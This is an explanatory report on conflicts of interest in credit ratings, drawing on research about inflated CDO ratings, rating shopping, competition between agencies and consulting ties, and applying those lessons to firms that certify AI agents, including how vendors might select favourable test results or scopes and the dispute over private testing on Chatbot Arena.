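The worst inflation occurred in ratings of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a security built from a pool of other debts, in this period often linked to home loans. The arranging bank divides the claims on the pool into layers, called tranches. Investors in the top tranche are paid first, and this tranche usually carries an AAA rating. Because investors accept lower interest on AAA debt, the arranger gains when an agency allows a larger AAA tranche.

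*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs and compared the AAA share that a leading agency's own model supported with the share the agency approved. The agency frequently approved more. An earlier draft (Griffin and Tang, 2009) put the average addition at 12.1 percentage points of the deal and reported that 84% of the adjustments were upward.

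The agency increased AAA tranches most for the weakest CDOs. In the fifth of deals with the smallest AAA tranches under the model, those tranches averaged 42.6% of the deal, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. It added almost nothing in the fifth with the largest AAA tranches under the model. As a result, AAA tranches ended up similar in size even though the pools behind them were different.

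An agency can have good reasons to depart from its model, since analysts may know something the model leaves out. Griffin and Tang checked whether the adjustments reflected experienced managers, insurance or other protection for investors, and found that they did not. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades, the opposite of what we would expect if the adjustments had reflected better information.

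The agency also departed from its published standard. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the CDOs it rated AAA met only its standard for AA, the next grade down. Accounting for both departures, Griffin and Tang calculate that the AAA tranches had, on average, only enough protection for a BBB rating, the lowest grade that still counts as a safe investment.

Comparing an agency's published ratings with its own calculations gives stronger evidence than counting downgrades after the crash, because the comparison does not depend on how the housing market turned out. By June 2009, S&P had downgraded 90% of the CDO tranches from 2005 to 2007 that it had originally rated AAA, according to the review by Bae and colleagues. But house prices had collapsed, and even an honest agency with a poor model would have had to make many downgrades.

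It is harder to establish whether anyone knowingly sold high grades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, searched more than two million emails from the agencies and found only a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Bolton and colleagues also cite the SEC's finding that senior analytical staff took part in fee negotiations. In a survey of finance professionals, 11% of 1,940 respondents said they had seen an agency change a rating under outside pressure.

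In a sample of subprime mortgage deals that the SEC examined, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business, so a rating agency that upset one of them risked losing a series of deals. The review by Bae and colleagues describes Frenkel's theory that an agency in such a market may want two reputations, one for accuracy among investors and one for leniency among its few repeat clients. The review also reports that large issuers of mortgage-backed securities received AAA ratings on a greater share of their deals between 2000 and 2006, and that the prices of those securities later fell further.

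### Does competition make ratings better or worse?

If clients can threaten to leave, more competition between agencies might increase the pressure to inflate ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this using the growth of Fitch, long a distant third behind S&P and Moody's. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could check whether S&P and Moody's behaved differently where it grew faster.

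Where Fitch's market share rose by 14 percentage points, a typical amount of variation in the data, the older agencies' ratings rose by the equivalent of a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. The estimate fell to one in nine when Becker and Milbourn controlled for each company's finances and fixed characteristics. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17.

Competition also seemed to make ratings less informative. Where Fitch had a small market share, companies rated below investment grade (the BBB line that separates safer from speculative debt) were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those above it, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share. This loss of information is a much bigger problem than a shift of a fraction of a step in the average rating, which might matter little to an investor who knew about it.

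Becker and Milbourn think that competition lowered the agencies' expected future profits, so they had less to lose from an inaccurate rating, as in the last row of the certifier example. Rating shopping is a less likely explanation, because S&P and Moody's rate almost all publicly issued American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. Ratings could rise with Fitch's share even if no agency lowered its standards, because some feature of an industry might both attract Fitch and improve the companies' credit. When they controlled for such hidden industry differences, the link between Fitch's share and ratings disappeared.

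Becker and Milbourn anticipated part of this objection. They found that Fitch's growth was not related to an industry's profits or its demand for debt, and they got similar results when they predicted Fitch's later share from its position in 1995. The two sides disagree about whether such checks are enough. The new result concerns how high the ratings were, so it does not by itself explain why they became worse at predicting defaults. But it does mean that treating the Fitch study as proof that competition inflates ratings is risky.

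Evidence from other markets is mixed. According to the review by Bae and colleagues, when S&P began to rate insurance companies, a market A.M. Best had previously had to itself, it set stricter standards for an equivalent grade. The stronger insurers paid for a second rating to show that they could meet those standards. In Canada, by contrast, the smaller agency DBRS gave more favourable ratings where the big three American agencies competed hardest.

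*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P's and Moody's ratings of government bonds were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS did, although DBRS appeared to be the more lenient newcomer.

The effect of competition is clearer in the CDO market. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that agencies adjusted their results upwards when a rival used more lenient assumptions. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, even though investors paid extra for the second opinion. A second rating is therefore a poor safeguard if each rater adjusts its standards to match the other.

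### The case for issuer-pays

Defenders of issuer-pays first point out that everyone can read the ratings. Otherwise, thousands of investors would have to repeat the same analysis or go without it. Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that public ratings have two uses. Pension funds and life insurers use them to judge how risky a bond is, and regulators and savers use them to check what the funds and insurers have bought with savers' money. If only the fund managers paid for ratings and saw them, regulators and savers could not use them for that check.

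The rated company also knows things that outsiders do not. According to Becker and Milbourn, agencies take an issuer's private information into account only when the issuer pays. In October 2000, an American rule stopped companies from giving confidential information to selected investors and analysts but exempted rating agencies. Bae and colleagues report in their review that upgrades and downgrades became more informative afterwards, which suggests that the agencies had useful information that investors could no longer get elsewhere.

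This argument is even stronger for AI agents. A company with public bonds has to publish accounts, and an outsider can rate it reasonably well from those. The vendor holds most of the evidence about an agent, so a rater that refused all dealings with vendors would avoid one conflict of interest but might have little to examine.

Issuer-pays also has a reasonable record on ordinary corporate bonds. Covitz and Harrison, in a study covered by the same review, looked at about 2,000 rating changes between 1997 and 2002 to see whether agencies delayed bad news for their most valuable clients. If agencies did this, bond prices would already have fallen by the time of the downgrade, and investors would be less surprised. But investors anticipated the downgrades of large issuers less than those of others, so the agencies seemed to care more about their reputations than about large clients. Corporate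 ratings clearly did not fail in the way CDO ratings did, though this evidence predates most of Fitch's growth and Mählmann's finding about long relationships is a reason for caution.

Mandel goes further and defends the mortgage ratings of 2006. Over the next ten years, mortgage securities and CDOs with higher initial ratings defaulted less often than those with lower ones. This is a weak test, because an agency could rate every security several grades too high and still rank them correctly. Many buyers, including banks that had to meet capital rules, relied on AAA to mean very safe, so a correct ranking was not enough for them.

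Mandel also argues that investors correct for some of the bias. They demand higher interest on securities with only one rating, where the issuer was more likely to have picked the most generous agency. But Strobl and Xia found no sign that investors corrected for S&P's generosity to valuable clients. Investors can easily count the ratings on a bond, but few know how much business its issuer brings to S&P.

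Payment by investors can bias ratings too, because investors who already own a bond do not want to see it downgraded. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which clients' holdings biased the ratings they paid for. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that agencies have inflated ratings to win business but finds that S&P's ratings stayed too high even where no issuer's fee was at stake. Changing who pays will not help if the analysts lack skill.

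Cole and Cooley's *Rating Agencies* puts most of the blame on regulators. In its model, reputation keeps issuer-paid ratings sound, and problems arise from rules that force institutions to rely on ratings.

American insurance regulators have in effect accepted part of each side's case. After the financial crisis they replaced agency ratings with their own models for judging insurers' holdings of residential and commercial mortgage-backed securities. They still rely on the agencies for other types of asset, according to *Rating Agencies* (2024), a page from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. The evidence supports a similar distinction. Payment by the issuer seems to have raised corporate bond ratings slightly and left them useful, but it did serious damage where products were complex and a few large clients controlled the business.

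### Which conditions apply to AI agents?

AI agents are closer in complexity to CDOs than to ordinary bonds, and they may be even harder to check from outside. Griffin and Tang came close to the rating agency's CDO results with a simple simulation, with a correlation of 0.82. Nobody outside AIUC and the vendor can run a similar check on an AIUC-1 certificate without access to the agent and the test cases. The controls that rest on an auditor's judgement also leave room for generous decisions like the agency's upward adjustments.

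Raters of agents probably depend on a few clients at present. AIUC-1 has only a handful of publicly named customers, and losing a prominent one could hurt AIUC's sales to others. No public figures show how much of AIUC's income comes from its largest customers. The market will look more like the one for corporate bonds if thousands of small vendors eventually buy certificates, and more like the one for mortgage securities if a few large software companies certify hundreds of agents each.

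The firms also differ in how much other business they have to protect. Schellman and BSI earn money from many kinds of audit, so they could lose clients who have never bought an AI agent if one careless AIUC-1 report caused a scandal. By the reasoning of Mathis and colleagues, this should make them more careful. AIUC has built its business around agents and has no comparable income from simpler products. It may still expect to grow quickly, which would give it a lot of future income to lose. Its investors' hopes therefore give it reason both to issue more certificates now and to protect the reputation it will need to sell them in five years.

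It is less clear how quickly buyers learn that a rating was wrong. An agency may rate a bond ten or twenty years before the issuer has to repay it, and defaults are rare. An AI agent, by contrast, may handle thousands of requests a day, so a serious fault can cause harm within hours of the sale, and in that respect feedback could be much faster.

But an agent's failure is often easier to hide than a default on a public bond. The financial firm in Trust3 AI's story learned of its agents' fault only through a regulator's audit. A buyer that notices a failure may keep quiet to protect its reputation. The rater can also argue that the vendor changed the model after the audit, or that the buyer connected a tool outside the certificate's scope. The rater's chance of being caught is therefore unknown, and it could be lower than for bonds even though the failures come sooner.

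Nobody appears to have measured how many buyers take agent ratings at face value. The security chiefs in the AIUC-1 consortium presumably want more evidence than a logo, and large companies can ask for the full audit report. A small firm that wants a customer-service agent may have no one to read it. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, careful buyers don't protect trusting ones, because a vendor can profit from an inflated rating as long as enough trusting buyers remain.

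Regulation could make rating inflation worse. If regulators required certificates or rewarded companies for having them, vendors would need one whether or not it was informative, and buyers would have less reason to care how strict the rater was. A large customer that refuses to buy uncertified agents but never reads the audit reports would create the same incentive.

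## How can a company shop for a favourable rating?

A vendor can shop for a favourable rating even when every rater is honest, as long as it has several results to choose from and can keep the others private.

### The arithmetic of the best result

Suppose an agent deserves a score of 70 out of 100. No rater can measure this exactly, because raters run different tests and the agent may respond differently each time. Assume that raters' scores are independent and follow a bell curve centred on 70 with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds fall between 65 and 75. A vendor that buys one rating and always publishes it shows buyers a score of 70 on average.

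If an agent's true score is 70 and ratings have a standard deviation of 5 points, a vendor that buys two ratings and publishes only the higher one shows buyers 72.8 on average. The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. The gap averages 1.13 standard deviations, so the higher score is on average 0.56 standard deviations, or 2.8 points, too high. With three raters, the highest score is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high.

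The same thing happens with pass/fail certificates. If a flawed agent has a 30% chance of passing any one test, the chance that it fails all three of three independent tests is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. Its vendor therefore has a 66% chance of getting at least one pass to advertise.

| Ratings sought | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Average published score (true score 70) | Chance that the flawed agent passes at least once |
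|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 72.8 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 74.2 | 66% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 75.8 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 77.7 | 97% |

Repeated attempts make the certificate less informative. Suppose half the agents on sale have this flaw, and the other half are sound and pass 90% of the time. If each vendor can try only once, 75% of certified agents are sound. With three tries each, the figure falls to 60%. With unlimited tries, every agent eventually gets a certificate, so only 50% of certified agents are sound, the same as if buyers chose at random.

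A buyer who knew that the vendor had sought three ratings and published the highest could correct for this by subtracting 0.85 standard deviations from the published rating. Shopping works because the buyer doesn't know how many ratings the vendor sought.

Buyers can also create a version of this problem by sorting a list and picking the top entry. *SOTA or Luck* (2026), a study of leaderboards for AI models, points out that sorting selects for favourable errors as well as ability, even if each model is tested only once. The top agent in a ranking of 100 has probably benefited from both.

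The figures in the table assume that the tests are independent, but real tests often overlap. An agent that falls for an attack in one rater's test will probably fall for it in another's. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated the effect of overlap when a developer privately tests 27 versions of one model. Because the versions make similar mistakes, the 27 tries give the developer about as much chance of a lucky score as 5 to 19 independent tries would, depending on how similar the versions are.

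The effect of luck also depends on how a rater combines its tests. A trust rating that averages several areas equally leaves the most room for luck in the area with the fewest tests. If one area has 1,000 test cases and another has 100 of the same kind, the smaller area causes ten times as much of the random variation in the total. Yang and Chen combined scores from a mathematics test with 1,319 questions and another test with 14,042. In one family of models they trained, the mathematics test accounted for 91% of the variation in the combined score.

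### Why complex products invite shopping

Issuers had paid for bond ratings since the 1970s, yet inflated ratings became a crisis only in the 2000s. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) explains the delay by the growing complexity of the rated assets. In its model, each agency's estimate is unbiased, but the issuer can look at several ratings and disclose only the most favourable before auctioning the asset. Ratings of a simple asset are nearly the same, so the issuer gains little from shopping until the asset is complex enough for them to differ substantially. Published ratings then become too high, although no agency has lowered its standards.

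The cost of a second rating explains why the change can be sudden. Suppose a second rating costs an agent's vendor $20,000, and each extra point on the published score brings in $10,000 of profit. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, a second one adds 0.56 points on average, worth $5,600, so the vendor won't buy it. If the standard deviation is 5 points, a second rating adds 2.8 points, worth $28,000, and the vendor buys it. In this example, shopping becomes profitable at a standard deviation of about 3.5 points.

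In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, more raters make the problem worse because each gives the issuer another chance of a high result. They find that ratings commissioned by investors would reduce the bias but might destroy the market for information.

AI agents are clearly complex products. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much a safety test's result depends on the AI model that grades the answers. Three of these AI judges scored 141 responses from four leading models. Differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average safety score, and their disagreements over particular responses for another 17%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Two honest raters that use different judges could easily publish different scores for the same agent.

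### Shopping and catering before 2008

Ratings shopping was a known practice in the market for mortgage securities. In a 2008 talk, Skreta and Veldkamp quoted Tom McGuire, a former chief of Moody's, who said that banks paid only if the agency delivered the rating they wanted. A bank that didn't get it could change the numbers in the deal or "try its luck with a competitor".

If issuers hide their lower ratings, investors should be suspicious of a security with only one rating. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, tested this on CDOs, which are securities built from pools of other debts. Tranches rated by only one agency, particularly S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and their downgrades were more severe.

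Benmelech and Dlugosz call this evidence suggestive, and there are other explanations. An issuer may skip the second rating on a small or weak deal to save the fee. If S&P's model set ratings too high, that would also give S&P-only tranches a poor record. Shopping that left a tranche with a single rating cannot explain most of the collapse, because more than 80% of tranches had two or three.

Competition can also inflate ratings through catering, in which an agency changes its own result to avoid losing the client. An issuer that shops only chooses among the results that agencies would have reached anyway. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches with two ratings defaulted more often than those with one. Shopping alone cannot explain this, since tranches that two agencies approved should have been safer.

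The two agencies also typically approved AAA tranches of the same size, even though their assumptions differed considerably. Catering to issuers is a better explanation than the innocent one, that issuers accepted the stricter agency's figure, because the agencies also raised their own figures when a rival was more lenient.

One study measured early downgrades and the other measured defaults of AAA tranches. Both could be right if shopping affected the minority of securities that had only one rating and catering affected many of those that had two.

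### The dispute over private credit ratings

Investors in public bonds can see when agencies disagree. But in private credit, where funds and insurers lend directly to companies, many borrowers have only a "private letter rating", which the agency shows to the borrower and selected investors. American insurers have a strong interest in these letters because their regulators let them hold less capital against a highly rated loan and treat an unrated loan as the riskiest kind.

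Scope Ratings (2026), a German rating agency, sent the European regulator a collection of news articles about this market. Several, from the Financial Times, cover a dispute that became public in May 2025. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates American insurance regulators, had found that private ratings were on average 2.74 notches (steps on the rating scale) higher than the assessments of its own valuation office. The gap was 3 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones.

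When Fitch used the study to criticise smaller rivals, one of them, Kroll Bond Rating Agency, called it "statistically unsound". The NAIC withdrew the study that month for further editorial work and had not published a new version by late October.

The study reports on 109 securities that moved in 2023 from the NAIC office's assessment to a private rating. Of these, 80% received a higher grade and 4% a lower one. Honest agencies could have produced a similar pattern, because an insurer is most likely to pay for a second opinion when it thinks the first was too strict, and it has little reason to use a lower one. Ordinary disagreement is less likely to explain the eight grades that rose by six notches or more, all of which came from smaller agencies.

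The insurance rules reward shopping because they treat an AAA the same whichever recognised agency gives it, so an insurer loses nothing by choosing the most generous agency. Absolute Strategy Research estimated that American life insurers would need another $30 billion to $35 billion of capital if their private ratings matched the NAIC's own assessments.

Much of the criticism has focused on Egan-Jones, which issued more than 3,600 ratings in 2024 with about 20 analysts. The company replied that its analysts have more than 13 days on average for each new deal, and that its ratings of 1,170 companies were on average within 0.19 notches of another major agency's. But those 1,170 ratings were public, and the dispute is about private ones. In March 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission questioned whether Egan-Jones could "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity". The company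 answered that it is independent because investors, not issuers, pay for most of its ratings. That defence is weak when the investor is an insurer that can hold less capital if the rating is high.

Several people at smaller agencies told the Financial Times that they would happily publish their private ratings. KBRA says it uses the same methods for private and public ratings and would welcome full regulation. Some of the resistance to publication comes from lenders. One told the news service 9fin that it would want to avoid publication "at all costs", even if some of its loans lost their ratings.

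On 16 April 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, asked the industry for evidence on two kinds of credit rating in its *Call for Evidence On the restricted subscription and private credit ratings* (2026). A private rating goes to the client who ordered it, who may share it with at most 150 people. The rating falls outside the EU's rules for rating agencies, and nobody may use it for regulatory purposes. A restricted subscription rating comes from a registered agency and goes only to selected subscribers, who can use it for regulatory purposes.

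ESMA listed cherry-picking among the possible risks of restricted subscription ratings. It also asked how often issuers seek such ratings from more than one agency for the same exposure. The fact that a regulator had to ask illustrates how hard shopping is to measure, since outsiders cannot count unpublished ratings.

### How an agent vendor could shop

A vendor of AI agents has more ways to shop for a favourable rating than a bond issuer, because it can vary the product as well as choose the rater.

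| Choice | How a vendor could use it | What the buyer would not see |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Sound out several auditors and hire the most lenient | The auditors that the vendor turned down |
| Standard | Choose a review of company policies over a test that attacks the agent | How the agent would have handled the attacks |
| Agent version | Submit a version tuned for the test | How the version on sale would have scored |
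| Scope | Leave out the riskiest tool, data or use | Failures outside the scope |
| Date | Book the audit just before a major update, or before testers adopt a new kind of attack | How the agent performs afterwards |
| Withdrawal | Stop when early results look bad, then try again later or elsewhere | The abandoned attempt |

A vendor can leave its agent's weakest functions out of the evaluation, which doesn't depend on luck the way retaking the same test does. Suppose a customer-service agent answers questions, issues refunds and changes account details. In the vendor's private trials, attacks succeed 1% of the time against question answering, 4% against refunds and 15% against account changes. A certificate requires an average below 5%. With all three functions in scope, the average is 6.7% and the agent fails. Without account changes, the average is 2.5% and it passes.

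Every statement on the resulting certificate is true, but a buyer who switches on account changes gets a function that attackers defeat 15% of the time. More tests within the same scope, or a second rater, would only confirm the certificate. Assigning the rater independently would not help if the vendor still set the scope, as it largely does under AIUC-1.

A narrow scope can also be reasonable. A vendor can't test its agent with every tool a customer might connect, and it may want to certify a stable function while still developing others. But a narrow scope misleads buyers when they assume the certificate covers the whole product.

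How a vendor sets up its agent for the test can also change the result. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, using data on 17 models in six harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs it step by step. Some harnesses suited some models better than others, and this effect had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. By the arithmetic above, choosing the best of six harnesses would raise a model's score by about 4.4 points on average.

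A buyer who gets the agent in that harness benefits from the gain, but one who runs the model in another harness may not. The leaderboard's own margins of error separated four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, but no pair remained separated once Messing accounted for the harnesses.

No public evidence shows how often vendors use these routes to obtain certificates. There is no register of abandoned audits, and a vendor that chose a convenient scope has no reason to announce it. The closest measured case in AI comes from a public ranking of models.

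### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. Arena turns these votes into a score similar to a chess player's Elo rating. It also lets developers test unreleased models under false names. By its own count in *Celebrating Community Impact* (LMArena), it had evaluated more than 300 such models and more than 400 public ones.

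In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from two million votes and found that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none. Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of variants they did not release. According to the paper's conference abstract, Meta then made one model public, which ranked second.

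In an experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the leaderboard. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, under a policy that had been public since March 2024. It also said that the scores of the two identical copies did not really differ, because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a developer that picks the higher of two scores still benefits from this kind of random difference.

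Arena's criticism of the simulated gains was stronger. In one passage, Singh and colleagues reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but in another they reported about 50 points from testing 20. Arena pointed out that the gain depended on the spread between variants, which the researchers had chosen. In Arena's own simulation, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

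Messing's later calculation comes close to Arena's figure. Publishing the best of 27 equally good variants would add 45 points with about 163 votes per model, but only about 10 with 3,464 votes, the median for a newly listed model. The gain falls because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes (45 × √(163/3,464) ≈ 10).

More votes or test cases do not remove errors caused by a judge's own preferences. When Messing replaced the human voters with one AI judge using one set of instructions, the gain was 56 points on the small sample and still 41 at 3,464 votes. Averaging three judges and five versions of the instructions reduced the gain to 7 points. A certificate based on thousands of simulated attacks could therefore still reward shopping if one AI model graded all of them.

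In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena separates luck from real differences between variants. It argues that if a developer tests ten versions and releases the one users like best, users get a better model, and that helping developers choose is part of a benchmark's job. This is a fair point as long as the public gets the winning version, but in April 2025 it did not. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the Llama 4 model Arena had tested was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the publicly available version to its tests.

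A developer can also use private tests to learn what the test rewards. Singh and colleagues found that adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to the live ranking. Still, a vendor that abandons an audit halfway may keep a useful list of the attacks that worked.

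Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and suggested limiting each developer to three variants at a time. Willison thought Arena's first response missed the main issue, that developers could test dozens of models and leave the weaker scores unpublished.

Arena chose a narrower remedy. On 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began marking a score as "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has collected enough new votes. Those votes correct for luck, because the developer chose which variant to release before they were cast. The label doesn't show the public how many variants the developer tried or how the others scored.

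A fresh test after selection would have a similar effect on certificates. The flawed agent in the earlier example has a 66% chance of earning a certificate within three tries. If it then had to pass a new test that the vendor could not repeat, its chance of ending up certified would fall to 20%. The vendor could still get the agent through both tests easily by leaving its weakest function out of scope.

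## What changes when the rater also sells advice, software or insurance?

A rating can be wrong even if the vendor submits its whole agent, takes one test and publishes the result, because the rater may hope to sell the vendor something else. Bundled services can bias a rating in three ways, one of which can make it too low.

A rater may end up reviewing its own work. From 1997, S&P sold a service that told companies what rating would follow a merger or share buyback they were considering. A company could complain if the real rating turned out lower. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) reports that the head of Fitch warned in 2001 that an agency that had guaranteed a company a AAA rating would find it harder to change its mind. Fitch began selling a similar service the next year.

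AIUC faces the same problem when it tests an agent it helped to prepare. Its co-founder Dattani confirmed in the interview with Cognitive Revolution that it gives such help. AIUC's largest customer needed only a few hours from its engineers or security team. AIUC worked "in a much more hands-on way" with its smallest customer, which had two or three employees, to put safeguards in place and fix the faults that testing had found.

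Selling a vendor a second product can also make a rater reluctant to fail the vendor's agent, even if the rater never worked on that agent. In the earlier example, a certifier refused a $50,000 fee because a false certificate would cost it $100,000 on average. Suppose the vendor also buys software that brings the certifier $60,000 in profit, and would cancel it after a refusal. Passing the agent now brings the certifier $110,000, which is more than the average cost of the false certificate.

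A rater that also sells advice or software for improving scores has a reason to be harsh on companies that haven't bought anything, because a low score creates a customer. Once a company buys, the rater has a reason to raise its score, because advice or software that never improved scores would be hard to sell.

### Consulting clients and better ratings

The clearest evidence on consulting income comes from India. In 2010 India's securities regulator made rating agencies disclose which rated companies also paid them for other services, such as risk management advice. Baghai and Becker used these disclosures to study 7,083 companies between 2010 and 2015, 473 of which bought other services at some point.

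Consulting clients had ratings about three notches higher than other companies in the same industry, but this is weak evidence of bias because strong companies buy more consulting. The agencies had sold other services in 31% of the cases where they gave an AAA rating, and in fewer than 1% of those where they rated a company below investment grade. Baghai and Becker therefore compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. Agencies that sold the company consulting rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that sold it none.

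The gap grew to about one notch for companies near an important cut-off whose ratings differed between agencies. Indian rules use these cut-offs to limit which bonds mutual funds and insurers may buy, so one notch can determine whether a bond is eligible. Baghai and Becker advise caution with this figure because they selected the companies partly by their ratings.

Consulting clients defaulted more often than other companies with the same rating, by about one percentage point in the following year, when the average default rate was 3.8%. This suggests that their higher ratings were not deserved. If consultants had discovered strengths that other agencies missed, or if their advice had made the companies safer, clients should have defaulted less often.

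The agencies may have been lenient, or the companies may have learned from the consultants how to satisfy the agency's model, and the data don't show which. India's agencies already sold consulting through separate subsidiaries, with rules meant to shield the analysts from commercial pressure, and the gap appeared anyway. It might have been larger before 2010, when outsiders could not see the payments.

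Similar bias can appear even when the rated company doesn't pay for the rating itself. Investors pay for most ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance risks. In 2019 Moody's bought a majority stake in the ESG rater Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought the ESG ratings arm of RobecoSAM. Companies that paid Moody's or S&P for credit ratings were now clients of the ESG raters' owners.

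Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, examined more than 25,000 ratings from before and after these purchases of ESG raters. Ratings of the new owners' existing clients rose by about 17% of a standard deviation, or 1.7 points on a scale where ratings typically differ from the average by 10. The increase was larger for clients that did more business with the owner and smaller for those that disclosed more about themselves.

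The clients issued more green bonds at lower cost, and Moody's and S&P kept more of their credit rating business. The ratings became worse at predicting later ESG news, so better information from the credit analysts is an unlikely explanation.

Shared owners can have a similar effect. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025) found in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* that when a company gained a major shareholder in common with an ESG rater, that rater upgraded it while other raters did not. Part of the increase came from favourable but unimportant information that passed through the shared owner. A venture fund with stakes in both a rater of AI agents and a vendor it rates would create the same tie, and buyers could not see it in the rater's price list.

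### Auditors' consulting fees

The evidence on accountants is less consistent. In 2001 American companies began to publish how much they paid their auditors for the audit and for other services. Researchers then tested whether auditors who earned large consulting fees were more lenient.

In *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors more for nonaudit services made more use of discretionary accruals, which are accounting entries that depend on managers' judgement, such as an estimate of how many customers will never pay. These companies were also more likely to report small earnings surprises, which can be a sign that managers adjusted the figures to reach a forecast. Companies that paid more for the audit itself showed fewer signs of earnings management.

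DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between consulting fees and going-concern warnings. An auditor must issue this warning when it seriously doubts that a client will survive the coming year, and a lenient auditor might leave it out. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* also found no significant link among manufacturers in financial trouble.

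The first finding may also be fragile. Ashbaugh and colleagues (2003) got different results when they adjusted the accruals for each company's performance, and they found no significant link between auditors' fees and whether companies met analysts' forecasts. This does not prove that auditors were independent, because, as *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* notes, the usual measures may be too weak to detect a problem.

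Researchers in India could compare several agencies' ratings of the same company, but a company normally has only one auditor, so nobody knows what a second would have decided. The two sides also measured different things. An auditor that omits a warning shortly before a bankruptcy risks a lawsuit, while one that accepts a generous estimate may never have to explain it. Consulting fees could therefore affect small judgements without changing the auditor's overall opinion.

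The United States did not wait for researchers to agree. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had also been its consultant. Section 201 forbids an accounting firm to audit a publicly traded company while also providing any of these services to it:

- bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems
- valuations and actuarial work
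- outsourced internal audits
- management or human resources functions
- broker, investment adviser or investment banking services
- legal services and expert services unrelated to the audit

The board that oversees auditors can add to this list of banned services. Auditors may sell an audit client other services, including most tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. They may sell any of the banned services to companies they do not audit.

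Most of Section 201's list deals with self-review. For example, an auditor that kept a company's books would have to check its own entries. The section does less to stop auditors from favoring valuable clients, because they can still earn large fees from tax advice and from the audit itself.

According to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, the limits on auditors seem to be working so far, in contrast to the treatment of rating agencies. Since 2009, a US rule has barred agencies from rating products they helped design. Agencies can still give feedback while working on a rating, but Baghai and Becker doubt that anyone can easily tell this feedback from advice.

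Neither rule applies to raters of AI agents. If a version of section 201 covered AIUC-1, AIUC could tell a vendor that its agent leaks customer data but could not build the filter to fix the leak.

### Security ratings and the sale of a remedy

Security ratings companies, such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard, grade other companies' cybersecurity without being asked. They scan the internet for weaknesses visible from outside, such as outdated software, exposed databases and leaked passwords, and turn the findings into a number or a letter grade. Much of their income comes from subscribers who want to monitor their suppliers. They also sell subscriptions to the companies they rate, so that those companies can study the findings and track their own scores.

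This model avoids the usual issuer-pays problem, since a company gets a score whether or not it pays. But a supplier that might lose a contract over a C rating has a strong reason to subscribe, so the rater can profit from scores that are low enough to worry suppliers. It can also profit from its own mistakes if subscribers can get them corrected more easily.

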